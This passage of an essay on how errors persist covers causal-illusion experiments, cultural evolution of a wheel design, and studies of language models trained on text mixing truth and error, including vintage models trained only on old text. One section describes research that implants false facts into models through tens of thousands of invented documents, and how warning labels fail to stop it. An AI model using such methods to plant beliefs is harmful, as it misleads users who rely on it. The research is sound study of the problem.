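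If he had treated only ten patients, 14 would have fitted the idea: eight treated patients who recovered and six untreated ones who did not. The number would also have been 14 if he had treated 30 patients but only 20% of all patients had recovered. Mistaken belief in the medicine should therefore be strongest when most patients are treated and most recover. According to *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, experiments have repeatedly found this pattern, even though Δ*p* was zero in all of them.

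The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* cites evidence that people believe most firmly in alternative medicine for conditions that often clear up on their own.

People who can choose whom to treat tend to create the misleading conditions themselves. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* notes that participants given this choice treat more than half of the patients. They use the medicine more when it seems to have no side effects, and so come to believe in it more. Bloodletting had obvious side effects, which should have made doctors use it less and notice more patients recovering without it. This is roughly what happened in Edinburgh once typhus patients began to faint easily. But earlier doctors had taken fainting as a sign that they had bled a patient enough, so a side effect discourages a treatment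 only if people recognize it as a side effect.

Someone who treats nearly everybody also has few untreated patients for comparison. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* points out that a difference between the two groups may then arise purely by chance. If a student leaves only two patients untreated, and 80% of patients recover with or without the medicine, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two will stay ill. The medicine would then seem to raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points or more. If both recover, the medicine looks slightly worse than no treatment, but two recoveries would be unlikely to change the mind of a student who had seen about thirty treated patients recover.

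### What people hear changes what they see

These experiments are the best laboratory evidence that experience can sustain an error without a misleading teacher. The participants saw accurate records of an illness they had been taught nothing about. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) compare the mistake to an optical illusion because anyone can make it under the right conditions.

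But before the experiment in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* began, the researchers told participants that the medicine Batatrim could cure the crises of the disease, though it was still being tested. Calling it a medicine already gave them a reason to expect it to work. Students playing doctor may also feel that they are supposed to treat patients, and no real patient suffers if they are wrong.

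The same researchers also told one group of people that eight of the first ten patients to take Batatrim had recovered, and gave another group the same recovery rate for patients who had not taken it. Both statements were true, but judging the medicine requires comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. People who had heard about treated patients went on to give the medicine more often, saw more patients recover after taking it, and came to believe more strongly that it worked.

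In this case a true report led to a false belief by changing what people did. The error is hard to assign to testimony or to experience, because the report determined which experience people had. A medical student who had heard only about bled patients who recovered would have been in a similar position. He would have bled most of his own patients, and their cases would have seemed to confirm what his teachers had told him.

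The Deusto students who believed in the paranormal gave Batatrim to more patients than the others did, and judged it more effective. Their belief had nothing to do with the medicine, so the experiment does not show that it caused the difference. A general habit of testing ideas by looking for successes could explain both their belief in the paranormal and how they used and judged Batatrim.

Teaching can reduce the error. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes an earlier experiment in which adolescents had a lesson on judging causes, then tested a useless drug and an effective one on patients. They gave the useless drug to fewer patients than pupils without the lesson did, and believed in it less. Both groups judged the effective drug accurately, so the lesson had not simply made pupils sceptical of everything. The pupils who had the lesson seem to have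 become more interested in what happened to patients who did not get the drug.

This suggests that the difficulty is mainly knowing which patients to compare, because pupils could use the evidence once they looked for it. However, the records in these experiments are easier to interpret than a doctor's, because every imaginary patient has the same illness and the same chance of recovery, and the computer reports the outcome at once. Louis knew that he needed to compare patients, but he still had to allow for differences in their ages and in the day they were first bled.

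### An old belief that hides a new cure

A false belief can also make it harder to recognise a treatment that works. In *The dark side of cognitive illusions* (2015), Ion Yarritu, Helena Matute and David Luque ran a two-phase experiment with imaginary patients. In the first phase, one group of participants came to believe strongly in a useless medicine, and the other group only weakly. In the second phase, every patient who took the useless medicine also took a new, effective one. The group with the stronger false belief had more difficulty learning that the new medicine worked.

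Participants had probably already credited the useless medicine with recoveries, which left less credit for the new one. The result depends on patients always taking the two medicines together, because participants could have told the two apart if some patients had taken only the effective one. Doctors seldom treated patients in a way that allowed this comparison. If a physician bled everyone with pneumonia and also began to feed them better, any improvement in their recovery could have strengthened his faith in bleeding.

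Yarritu and colleagues created the false belief by showing people misleading cases, without appealing to authority. The problems that continued after better evidence arrived therefore came from misleading experience. A belief learned from a respected teacher might well have the same effect, but this experiment did not test that.

### A wheel that got faster while nobody understood it

All these experiments concern errors, but cultural transmission can also improve a technique without giving anyone a correct idea of how it works, as Maxime Derex and colleagues found in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019).

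In one experiment, students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which allows 12⁴, or 20,736, arrangements. The students worked in 14 chains of five and earned more money for faster wheels. Each student had five attempts and learned the wheel's speed after every one. The next student in the chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

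A wheel's speed depends on two things. It turns more easily if its weights are close to the axle, and it starts faster if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the front. After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would tie. Someone guessing at random would get about 3.3 right.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
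|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Correct predictions out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved around 70% of the available improvement. Their understanding barely changed, though the estimate is imprecise and allows for a gain of up to a quarter of a point per student, or one point over the whole chain. Even with that gain, the fifth student would have answered about four questions in ten wrong.

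The students could measure how fast a wheel was, so they did not need to know why. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* concludes from such work that improvement requires only that people copy successful solutions and not unsuccessful ones. People who practised bloodletting had no comparable way to measure how well it worked.

Psychologists at the University of Stirling had already shown that people improve a design more when they can easily judge whether it works. They had chains of people build towers as tall as they could. When the researchers measured each tower as soon as it was finished, later builders did steadily better. In other chains, the researchers waited five minutes and tested the tower's stability before measuring it, which made it harder for builders to judge whether a new design would succeed. People in those chains kept more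 closely to their own group's design, and the towers hardly improved.

Derex and colleagues also ran 14 chains in which each student passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters along with the two arrangements. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights near the axle and 17 received one about the centre of mass. Only six received a theory that covered both, and the other 18 got something irrelevant. The wheels improved no faster than in the chains without theories.

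The theories did affect what students learned. Those who had inherited the idea about the axle understood that principle better than students without a theory, but understood the centre of mass worse. Those with the other idea showed the reverse. This seems to be because both groups built mostly wheels that suited their theory, and so never saw what else could make a wheel fast. Students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding.

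The theories the students inherited were often correct but incomplete, and the students had a real wheel to experiment on. Even so, the theories limited what they learned by limiting what they tried. A doctor who had learned to treat fever by bleeding was in a worse position, because he needed to see what happened to feverish patients who weren't bled, and he had been taught to bleed them.

Other researchers doubt that understanding matters as little as the wheel experiment suggests. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a repeat of the experiment in Gothenburg, where students brought general technical knowledge to the task and each chain gradually eliminated poor options. It concludes that using a device repeatedly may also improve people's understanding of it. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural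 evolution* cites another experiment of the same design in which understanding helped people improve the wheel. Five students with five attempts each may have had too little time to work out the physics.

The task also stayed the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people can copy a technique successfully without understanding it until conditions change, when they often need to know why it worked to adapt it. The navy's switch from lemons to limes fits this argument, since doctors who believed that acid prevented scurvy had no reason to expect limes to fail.

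## Language models trained on text that mixes truth and error

The students in Lille could test a wheel by rolling it down a track and timing it. A language model in pretraining can't run experiments, and its training text contains both true and false claims. If the text gives both a true and a false answer to the same question, training rewards the model for assigning each a probability that matches how often it occurs. It isn't obvious why the model should ever favor the true answer.

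How errors in training text affect a language model seems to depend on the kind of error. Scattered errors follow no common rule, so they differ from one source to the next. A coherent error is a false rule, such as a false theory, that gives the same kind of wrong answer every time. An apothecary's clerk who misreads doses makes scattered errors, while a physician who bleeds every feverish patient because he believes in the theory of humours makes a coherent one.

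### Every problem solved twice

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares the two kinds of error in mathematics, where the right answer is not in dispute. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

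One problem is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*. Multiplying out gives 6*x* + 15 − 4*x*, so the answer is 2*x* + 15. In the corpus with scattered errors, the wrong solution contained a random mistake and ended in, for example, 2*x* + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. If the rule is *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, the wrong answer to this problem is always 2*x* + 5.

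Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that his error-making program could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only reproduces those frequencies scores 50%. A higher score means that the model favors correct solutions.

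Researchers more often compare the correct solution with a single wrong one and count how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. This can be badly misleading. Suppose an error can take twelve forms, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and can't predict which form an error will take. It gives 50% to the correct solution and divides the other 50% among the twelve wrong ones, about 4.2% each. The correct solution is then twelve times as probable as any wrong one, so it comes out ahead in every comparison, even though the model gives truth and error equal probability overall. In Krestnikov's corpus with scattered errors, problems had an average of twelve possible wrong solutions.

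The table gives his results in per cent. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Scattered errors: share against all possible wrong solutions | Scattered errors: share against the one in the corpus | Scattered errors: comparisons won | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
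| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

When the errors were scattered, the largest of these models assigned the correct solution a probability of 59.0%, nine percentage points more than copying the corpus would give. This advantage appears three times as large if the only wrong solution considered is the one in the corpus, and four times as large if it is measured by comparisons won.

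The smaller models showed no preference for the truth, but their low scores don't mean that they preferred errors, because they also gave some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in the corpus. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a related set of problems with no errors, where the score should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so a slight preference for the truth in the small models could have gone unnoticed. In a second corpus, built differently, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

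With coherent errors, no model in the table preferred the correct solution. The scores fall slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter texts get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. Their scores ranged from 54.5% to 56.8% with scattered errors and from 49.3% to 50.7% with coherent ones.

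One false rule was an exception. It added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Models favored the correct solution over this rule's solution 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, although each problem had only one possible wrong solution. A model can therefore favor the truth over a consistent false rule, at least when the rest of the working is correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

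### Majorities and divided errors

Real corpora seldom contain truth and error in equal proportions. When the error was coherent, Krestnikov's smallest models favored the majority solution. They assigned a higher probability to the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. These figures are not inflated, because each problem had only one wrong solution.

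Scattered errors did not displace the correct solution in the same way. When the training text had four different wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the time. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1% of the time, or 31.4% among solutions of equal length.

When the errors in the training text are scattered, a model that always writes the most likely next piece of text will often give the correct solution just because the wrong ones split the remaining probability. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve problems themselves, and those trained with scattered errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. The usual comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to what a user would see, although it is a poor measure of preference.

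Much the same is true of readers. A student can find the best-supported treatment for fever by counting if half the books recommend rest and the others each recommend something different, but not if the others all recommend bleeding. Humoral medicine was much closer to the second case, because its authors mostly agreed that patients needed bleeding, though they disagreed about which vein to open or how much blood to take.

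### An explanation that failed its own tests

Krestnikov's original explanation, which gave his paper its title, was that training favours truth only when truth is easier to compress. A program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space, because it needs to record only what it would have got wrong. Correct solutions all follow from a few rules of algebra, which a model can store once. Random mistakes follow no rule, so each must be stored separately. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so training would not favour the truth over it.

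If that were the mechanism, models should favor the truth more when the false rule is longer. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov reported that replacing one false rule per type of problem with two, chosen between at random, raised the share of comparisons won by the correct solution from 47% to 79%. But two rules also allow two wrong solutions. When he later added up the probability of both, the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

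Krestnikov then tried a single rule that needed a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct share rose from 55.6% with the shortest table to 71.8% with the longest when measured against the wrong solution in the corpus. It fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the wrong solutions the table could have produced. The models had not learned the longer tables, so they spread their probability over the possible entries. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that longer false theories do worse against the truth, and now treats compression only as a possible interpretation.

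Another experiment suggests that the correct share depends on whether the model can predict the error. Krestnikov kept the same set of possible wrong solutions, about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed the rule for choosing one. When the choice was random, the correct share in models with at least 418 million parameters was 55% to 57%. When a visible digit in the problem determined the choice, so that a model could learn which mistake to expect, the share was 43% to 45%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%.

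This doesn't show that the models preferred the error. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still held 65% against the particular wrong one that the digit selected. The models may only have assigned the correct solution a lower probability, and Krestnikov can't tell which happened because he no longer has the trained models. The safer conclusion is that a model loses its small preference for truth when it can learn to predict the mistake. Humoral theory's errors were similarly predictable. A reader who knew that a patient was flushed and feverish in spring could guess that the physician would blame an excess of blood.

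These corpora are also narrower than real text, in which other facts may conflict with a false rule. Krestnikov came closer to real text by making false copies of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with the names replaced, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and false text preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. In another variant, he added checks to the false mathematics that linked one kind of problem to another, and the models then preferred the correct solution in 61% to 71% of comparisons. This suggests that cross-checks in the text can expose a coherent error. But he measured this variant only by how often the models preferred the correct solution, so the result needs repeating with the better measure.

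### When true statements appear together

In Krestnikov's main corpora, a solution gives no clue about whether the next one is right. Real documents often do, since an author who gets one fact wrong may well get others wrong too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model could use such clues.

Their artificial corpus consists of pairs of statements, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with a nationality. In a share *ρ* of the pairs both statements are true, and in the rest both are random. Suppose *ρ* is one half. A model that ignores the first statement can give the right nationality only about 50%. A model that notices that the first statement is true can give it nearly 100%, and after a false first statement it can spread its bets. With a large number of possible answers, the saving in prediction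 error is

*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

This saving is 1 bit per pair when *ρ* is one half and only 0.08 bits when 99% of the pairs are true. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very simple model on a corpus in which 99% of the pairs were true, and even this small saving was enough for it to learn to distinguish true first statements from false ones. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of examples, but still predicted the true answer after a false first statement. After about 7,500 batches, a simple classifier could suddenly detect from the model's internal numbers whether the first statement was true. At about the same time, the model began to give the true answer a lower probability when the first statement was false.

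The model compares what it reads with what it has memorised. When it reads about France's capital, it retrieves "Paris". The two signals largely cancel if the text also gives Paris, but not if it gives Rome. The model then rescales its internal signal to a standard size. After a true statement, less of the signal remains to compete with the memorised answer to the next question, so the rescaling makes that answer stand out more.

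The behavior of a full-sized model, Llama 3 8B, fits this account. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the eight-billion-parameter model sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal numbers in the direction that separates true from false statements raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

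The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. Readers labelled events in 2,913 news articles as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But in this kind of labelling, "false" generally means that the text presents an event as not having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would count as a cluster of falsehoods.

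In the artificial corpus, "true" also means the answer that occurs most often. The false answers are random, so no single error is common. If most books in a corpus recommended bleeding, this mechanism would group bleeding with the true statements and make the model less confident after reading a doctor who opposed it. The mechanism can help a model tell careful sources from careless ones if the careful ones are usually right.

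### Invented documents about a false fact

A few researchers have deliberately planted coherent errors in much larger models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, further trained finished models on documents another model had written to support a false claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim they produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, including imitation news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

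They implanted 24 false claims this way, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The model then used the implanted claim in tasks that never mentioned it. For instance, when asked to write software for a smart oven, it could put the wrong temperature in the code. It usually kept to the claim even when told that its recent training had contained something false, or when a second model argued against it for four turns. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference. Qwen sometimes recalled that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

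Implanted beliefs were less firm when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. Pretraining therefore gives some protection, though mostly against claims that conflict with much of what the model has learned. Larger models were no harder to mislead, and on some tests they believed the implanted claims more firmly.

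Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents mattered. Models learned the false claim better when the documents were consistent with one another and stated it directly. More varied documents helped the models apply the claim to distantly related questions. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. By contrast, people in Lynne Zucker's experiment with the drifting light held on to an error longer when it came from somebody with an official title. Replacing the documents' technical language with everyday words weakened the models' belief on some tests, perhaps because it also made the documents vaguer.

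This method probably favours the false claim more than pretraining would, because all the invented documents supported the claim and came after the model's general training. The false claim usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which is a small number compared with a whole corpus but a large one for an obscure topic.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later attempt to do this without separate training for each claim. The researchers trained a model on invented documents supporting many false facts, with the relevant fact at the top of each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in its prompt, the text a user gives it, as something it had learned in pretraining. It came close to models trained on a single claim on some tests but fell short on others. The more facts they used in training, the more often the model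 believed new ones.

### Labelling a claim as false

Modern books describe humoral medicine at length and call it wrong. People who read these books don't come to believe in black bile, but we can't assume the same of a language model trained on them, because training rewards the model for predicting the description of humoral medicine as well as the statement that it is wrong.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting a notice at the top of every invented document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both weakened belief in the most absurd claims, but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the notice and answered that the contents were false, but they didn't apply this while learning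 from the documents.

Telling the models to pretend worked better. The researchers rewrote the material as conversations and began each by stating the false claim, saying it was false, and instructing the model to act as if it were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the models no longer believed the claim, so they had apparently learned to play a part. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened belief but didn't always prevent it.

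A label can therefore fail to stop a model from learning a claim, but this doesn't show that histories of medicine teach models to believe in the humours. In the experiment, a short warning preceded several hundred words written as if the claim were true. A history of bloodletting usually gives reasons against the practice throughout, and is consistent with many other texts in the corpus. Slocum and colleagues did not test documents that argue against a claim. The humours also conflict with so much modern biology that they probably resemble the absurd claims, for which the labels worked. A model would be more likely to learn a plausible error in a narrow field, such as the 5-micron line, despite a brief correction.

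### Medical advice that has changed

Widely used language models were trained on both old medical advice and the studies that overturned it. TruthfulQA (2022), an early test, asked questions that many people answer wrongly, and the models of the time often repeated the popular falsehood. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The Cochrane Collaboration updates many of its systematic reviews of medical research as new evidence appears. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) identified 512 questions on which the verdict had changed and tested eight language models on them. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 update concluded that they may help a little. The models had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not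 enough information" without looking anything up, and they gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions.

The figures don't support Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models had memorised outdated knowledge. Random guessing among the three possible answers would produce the outdated one a third of the time, and two of the models gave it slightly less often than that. Someone who always answered "not enough information" would have given the outdated verdict on 46% of the questions, because that was the old verdict on 237 of them. On those 237 questions the verdict moved from uncertainty to an answer, and on another 160 it moved from an answer to uncertainty. Only the other 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted", so fewer than a quarter of the changes could be reversals of belief like the abandonment of bloodletting.

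Their evidence about the corpus is more useful. The training corpus of one model, OLMo 2, is public, so they could search it for the reviews' titles. Older reviews appeared more often than newer ones because people had more time to cite and discuss them. A new finding therefore starts out in the minority, however good it is. In Krestnikov's experiments, models usually favored a coherent error when it made up most of the text, which is some reason to expect outdated advice to persist. But a review that overturns an old practice also discusses it, and counting titles doesn't show whether a text recommends the practice or rejects it.

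A model could avoid repeating an outdated majority view if it gave more weight to stronger evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) asked 22 downloadable models to grade the evidence for clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their answers were no better than chance. A simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers did better, scoring 71.8 in the typical model, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But the classifier relied on wording for much of this result, and it did not carry over from one medical topic or grading system to another.

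The test was unfair to the models in one respect. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 came from single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh had sorted into three bands by their risk of bias relative to the other trials in the collection. The models had no way to know where one band ended and the next began. The collection also included 395 practices that a trial had overturned, and nearly all of these kept the high grade they had seemed to deserve beforehand, so a model that gave them a low grade because it knew about the reversal would have been marked wrong. The study shows that these models could not reproduce the grades, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot tell a good trial from a bad one.

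### What a model looks up

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so an outdated answer can come from the training text, a page the chatbot found, or a mistake in using that page. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on 721 changes in medical guidelines. Even leading models had trouble tracking which advice applied when, and letting them search gave only limited help.

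In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, so the models did not have to find the evidence themselves. The test covered 1,709 changes in all. Another model then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was medically correct, and included everything that had changed.

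| Model | Recognised the change | Medically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the best) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Two doctors checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found a similar gap, with 92% recognising the change and 52% including all of it.

Most of these failures had little to do with outdated content, which appeared in only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers. More often an answer left out a detail, such as a condition on which patients should get the treatment, or misstated the strength of the recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content to 4.3%, but hardly changed how often they included the whole revision. An answer could also omit a detail and still be medically correct. Old beliefs absorbed in training therefore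 seem to do limited damage when a model is given the correct text.

False text that a model reads while answering poses a different problem from false text in its training data. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye complaint called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She posted invented material about it online, including two fake papers that openly stated they were made up. Within weeks of the first posts, several chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real condition.

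The chatbots' early answers more likely came from web searches than from training, because developers usually take months to train and release a model. Later models may also have learned about the invented disease in training, along with the news reports that exposed it. A tester could separate the effects of search and training by turning off web search and comparing a model whose training data ends before 2024 with one whose data ends later.

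## Language models trained only on old text

Comparing models with different cutoff dates can also help us study much older errors. A modern language model has learned from both humoral medicine and two centuries of objections to it, so when it rejects bloodletting, we can't tell whether the old evidence alone would have been enough. A vintage language model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, tests this more directly. A model whose text stops at the end of 1848 has learned the case that foul air causes cholera, but not Snow's case that water spreads it.

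Telling a modern model to imagine that it is 1848 is a poor substitute for training a model only on old text. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn that such an instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge. A modern model might avoid the word "bacillus" but still identify water as the source of a disease.

### How to build one

Developers start with scanned books and newspapers of known date, discard everything published after a cutoff, and use text-recognition software to turn the page images into text. They then pretrain a model from scratch, because a model already trained on modern text would retain modern knowledge. Old text is scarce and the software misreads worn type, so these models learn from less text than modern ones, and that text contains more errors.

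Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie in *Introducing talkie*. When they released it in April 2026, it was the largest model trained only on old text that they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. They chose that cutoff because later works are still in copyright in the United States. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. Its training corpus contains 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from Harvard Library's digitised books.

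After pretraining, a model can only continue a text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of good answers. Modern examples would bring in modern ideas, so Talkie's developers used old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides. Luo and colleagues built each answer from a passage in an old document, using only words from that passage and a short list of common ones such as "the". A modern model wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, so they had people check the questions for knowledge from later times.

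### How later knowledge gets in

When a user asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. Roosevelt took office in 1933, so the filter must have missed some text from after 1930.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later text into their model, TypewriterLM, to library catalogues, which may date a whole series by the year it began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so the filter let in a later volume that described the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia, founded in 1918. An early version of the model could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training text included later volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

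Footnotes are a particular danger in medical texts, because a later editor may use them to correct the original author. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, tried to build a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. Many of the books had no date, so Liu first dated them by the earliest dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The model trained on these books could name an emperor's reign that began after 1850. Liu dated the books again, removed suspicious paragraphs, and searched for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not covered. One medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

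### How to check the cutoff

If a model has learned nothing about a period, descriptions of its events should be harder to predict. Researchers measure this as surprise, in bits per byte of text (a byte is roughly one letter):

surprise = −log₂ *p*(description) / number of bytes

Luo and colleagues tested language models on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM predicted events before its cutoff better than later ones, with an average surprisal of 1.24 bits per byte against 1.60. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, predicted recent events at least as well as old ones, so the difference is not simply due to the way people describe recent events.

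They also asked the models about 1,744 of these events. A correct answer had to give the right year and an accurate detail that was not in the question. For each model, the table gives the surprise measured before question-and-answer training, where that version exists, and the best recall score.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Surprise before cutoff | Surprise after cutoff | Earlier events recalled |
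|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 5.6% |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0% |

Only about one in 1,168 of TypewriterLM's answers about later events met this standard, and none of the other three models' answers did. But a model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of any later text that leaked into it. TypewriterLM recalled only one in sixteen of the events before its cutoff. If leaked events are equally hard to recall, one correct answer suggests that its corpus covers about sixteen of the later events.

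Measuring a model's surprise at later events can fail to reveal later text in its corpus. Liu trained two small models that differed only in their text, one on a corpus meant to end at 1840 and the other on the same corpus with later court records added. Relative to a modern model, the first was 33% more surprised by events after 1840 than by those up to 1820, and the second 16%. The test therefore responds to how well the corpus covers a period, but none of Liu's tests of the model revealed the later material still in the corpus. A few later notes may do little harm, since the models Slocum and colleagues trained usually needed thousands of documents to adopt a false claim. Anyone planning a medical test would still have to search the corpus itself for the correction.

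### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of Talkie on modern web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and the choice of subjects in old books explain much of the remaining gap.

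Talkie can also make some use of information that its corpus could not have contained. When its developers showed it a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, it wrote some correct programs, all of them single lines or small changes to an example. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

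Talkie does better than its twin on questions about its own period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930, and measured which of several answers each model gave the highest probability. Talkie chose correctly on 44% of the questions about facts and reasoning, compared with 34% for the twin. The version of Talkie trained to answer questions scored only 25%. When models had to write their own answers, those trained on old text were not competitive with commercial ones. An experimenter would therefore learn more from the original pretrained model's probabilities than from a conversation with its chatbot version.

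A cutoff of 1930 does not give a model the outlook of 1930 either. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 separate copies of Talkie "what year is it?", and the median answer was around 1860. One reply to another question named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as president. Much of the corpus dates from the nineteenth century, as do some of the etiquette manuals used in the later training.

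A single corpus of old text can include a defence of bleeding from 1820, a sanitary report from 1850 and a bacteriology textbook from 1910. A model's answer to a medical question may depend on which of these the wording of the question resembles. To test the model's medical beliefs, a tester would need to state a date and ask in several styles.

### GPT-1900 and the new physics

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900 and gave it evidence that had led physicists to abandon parts of classical physics.

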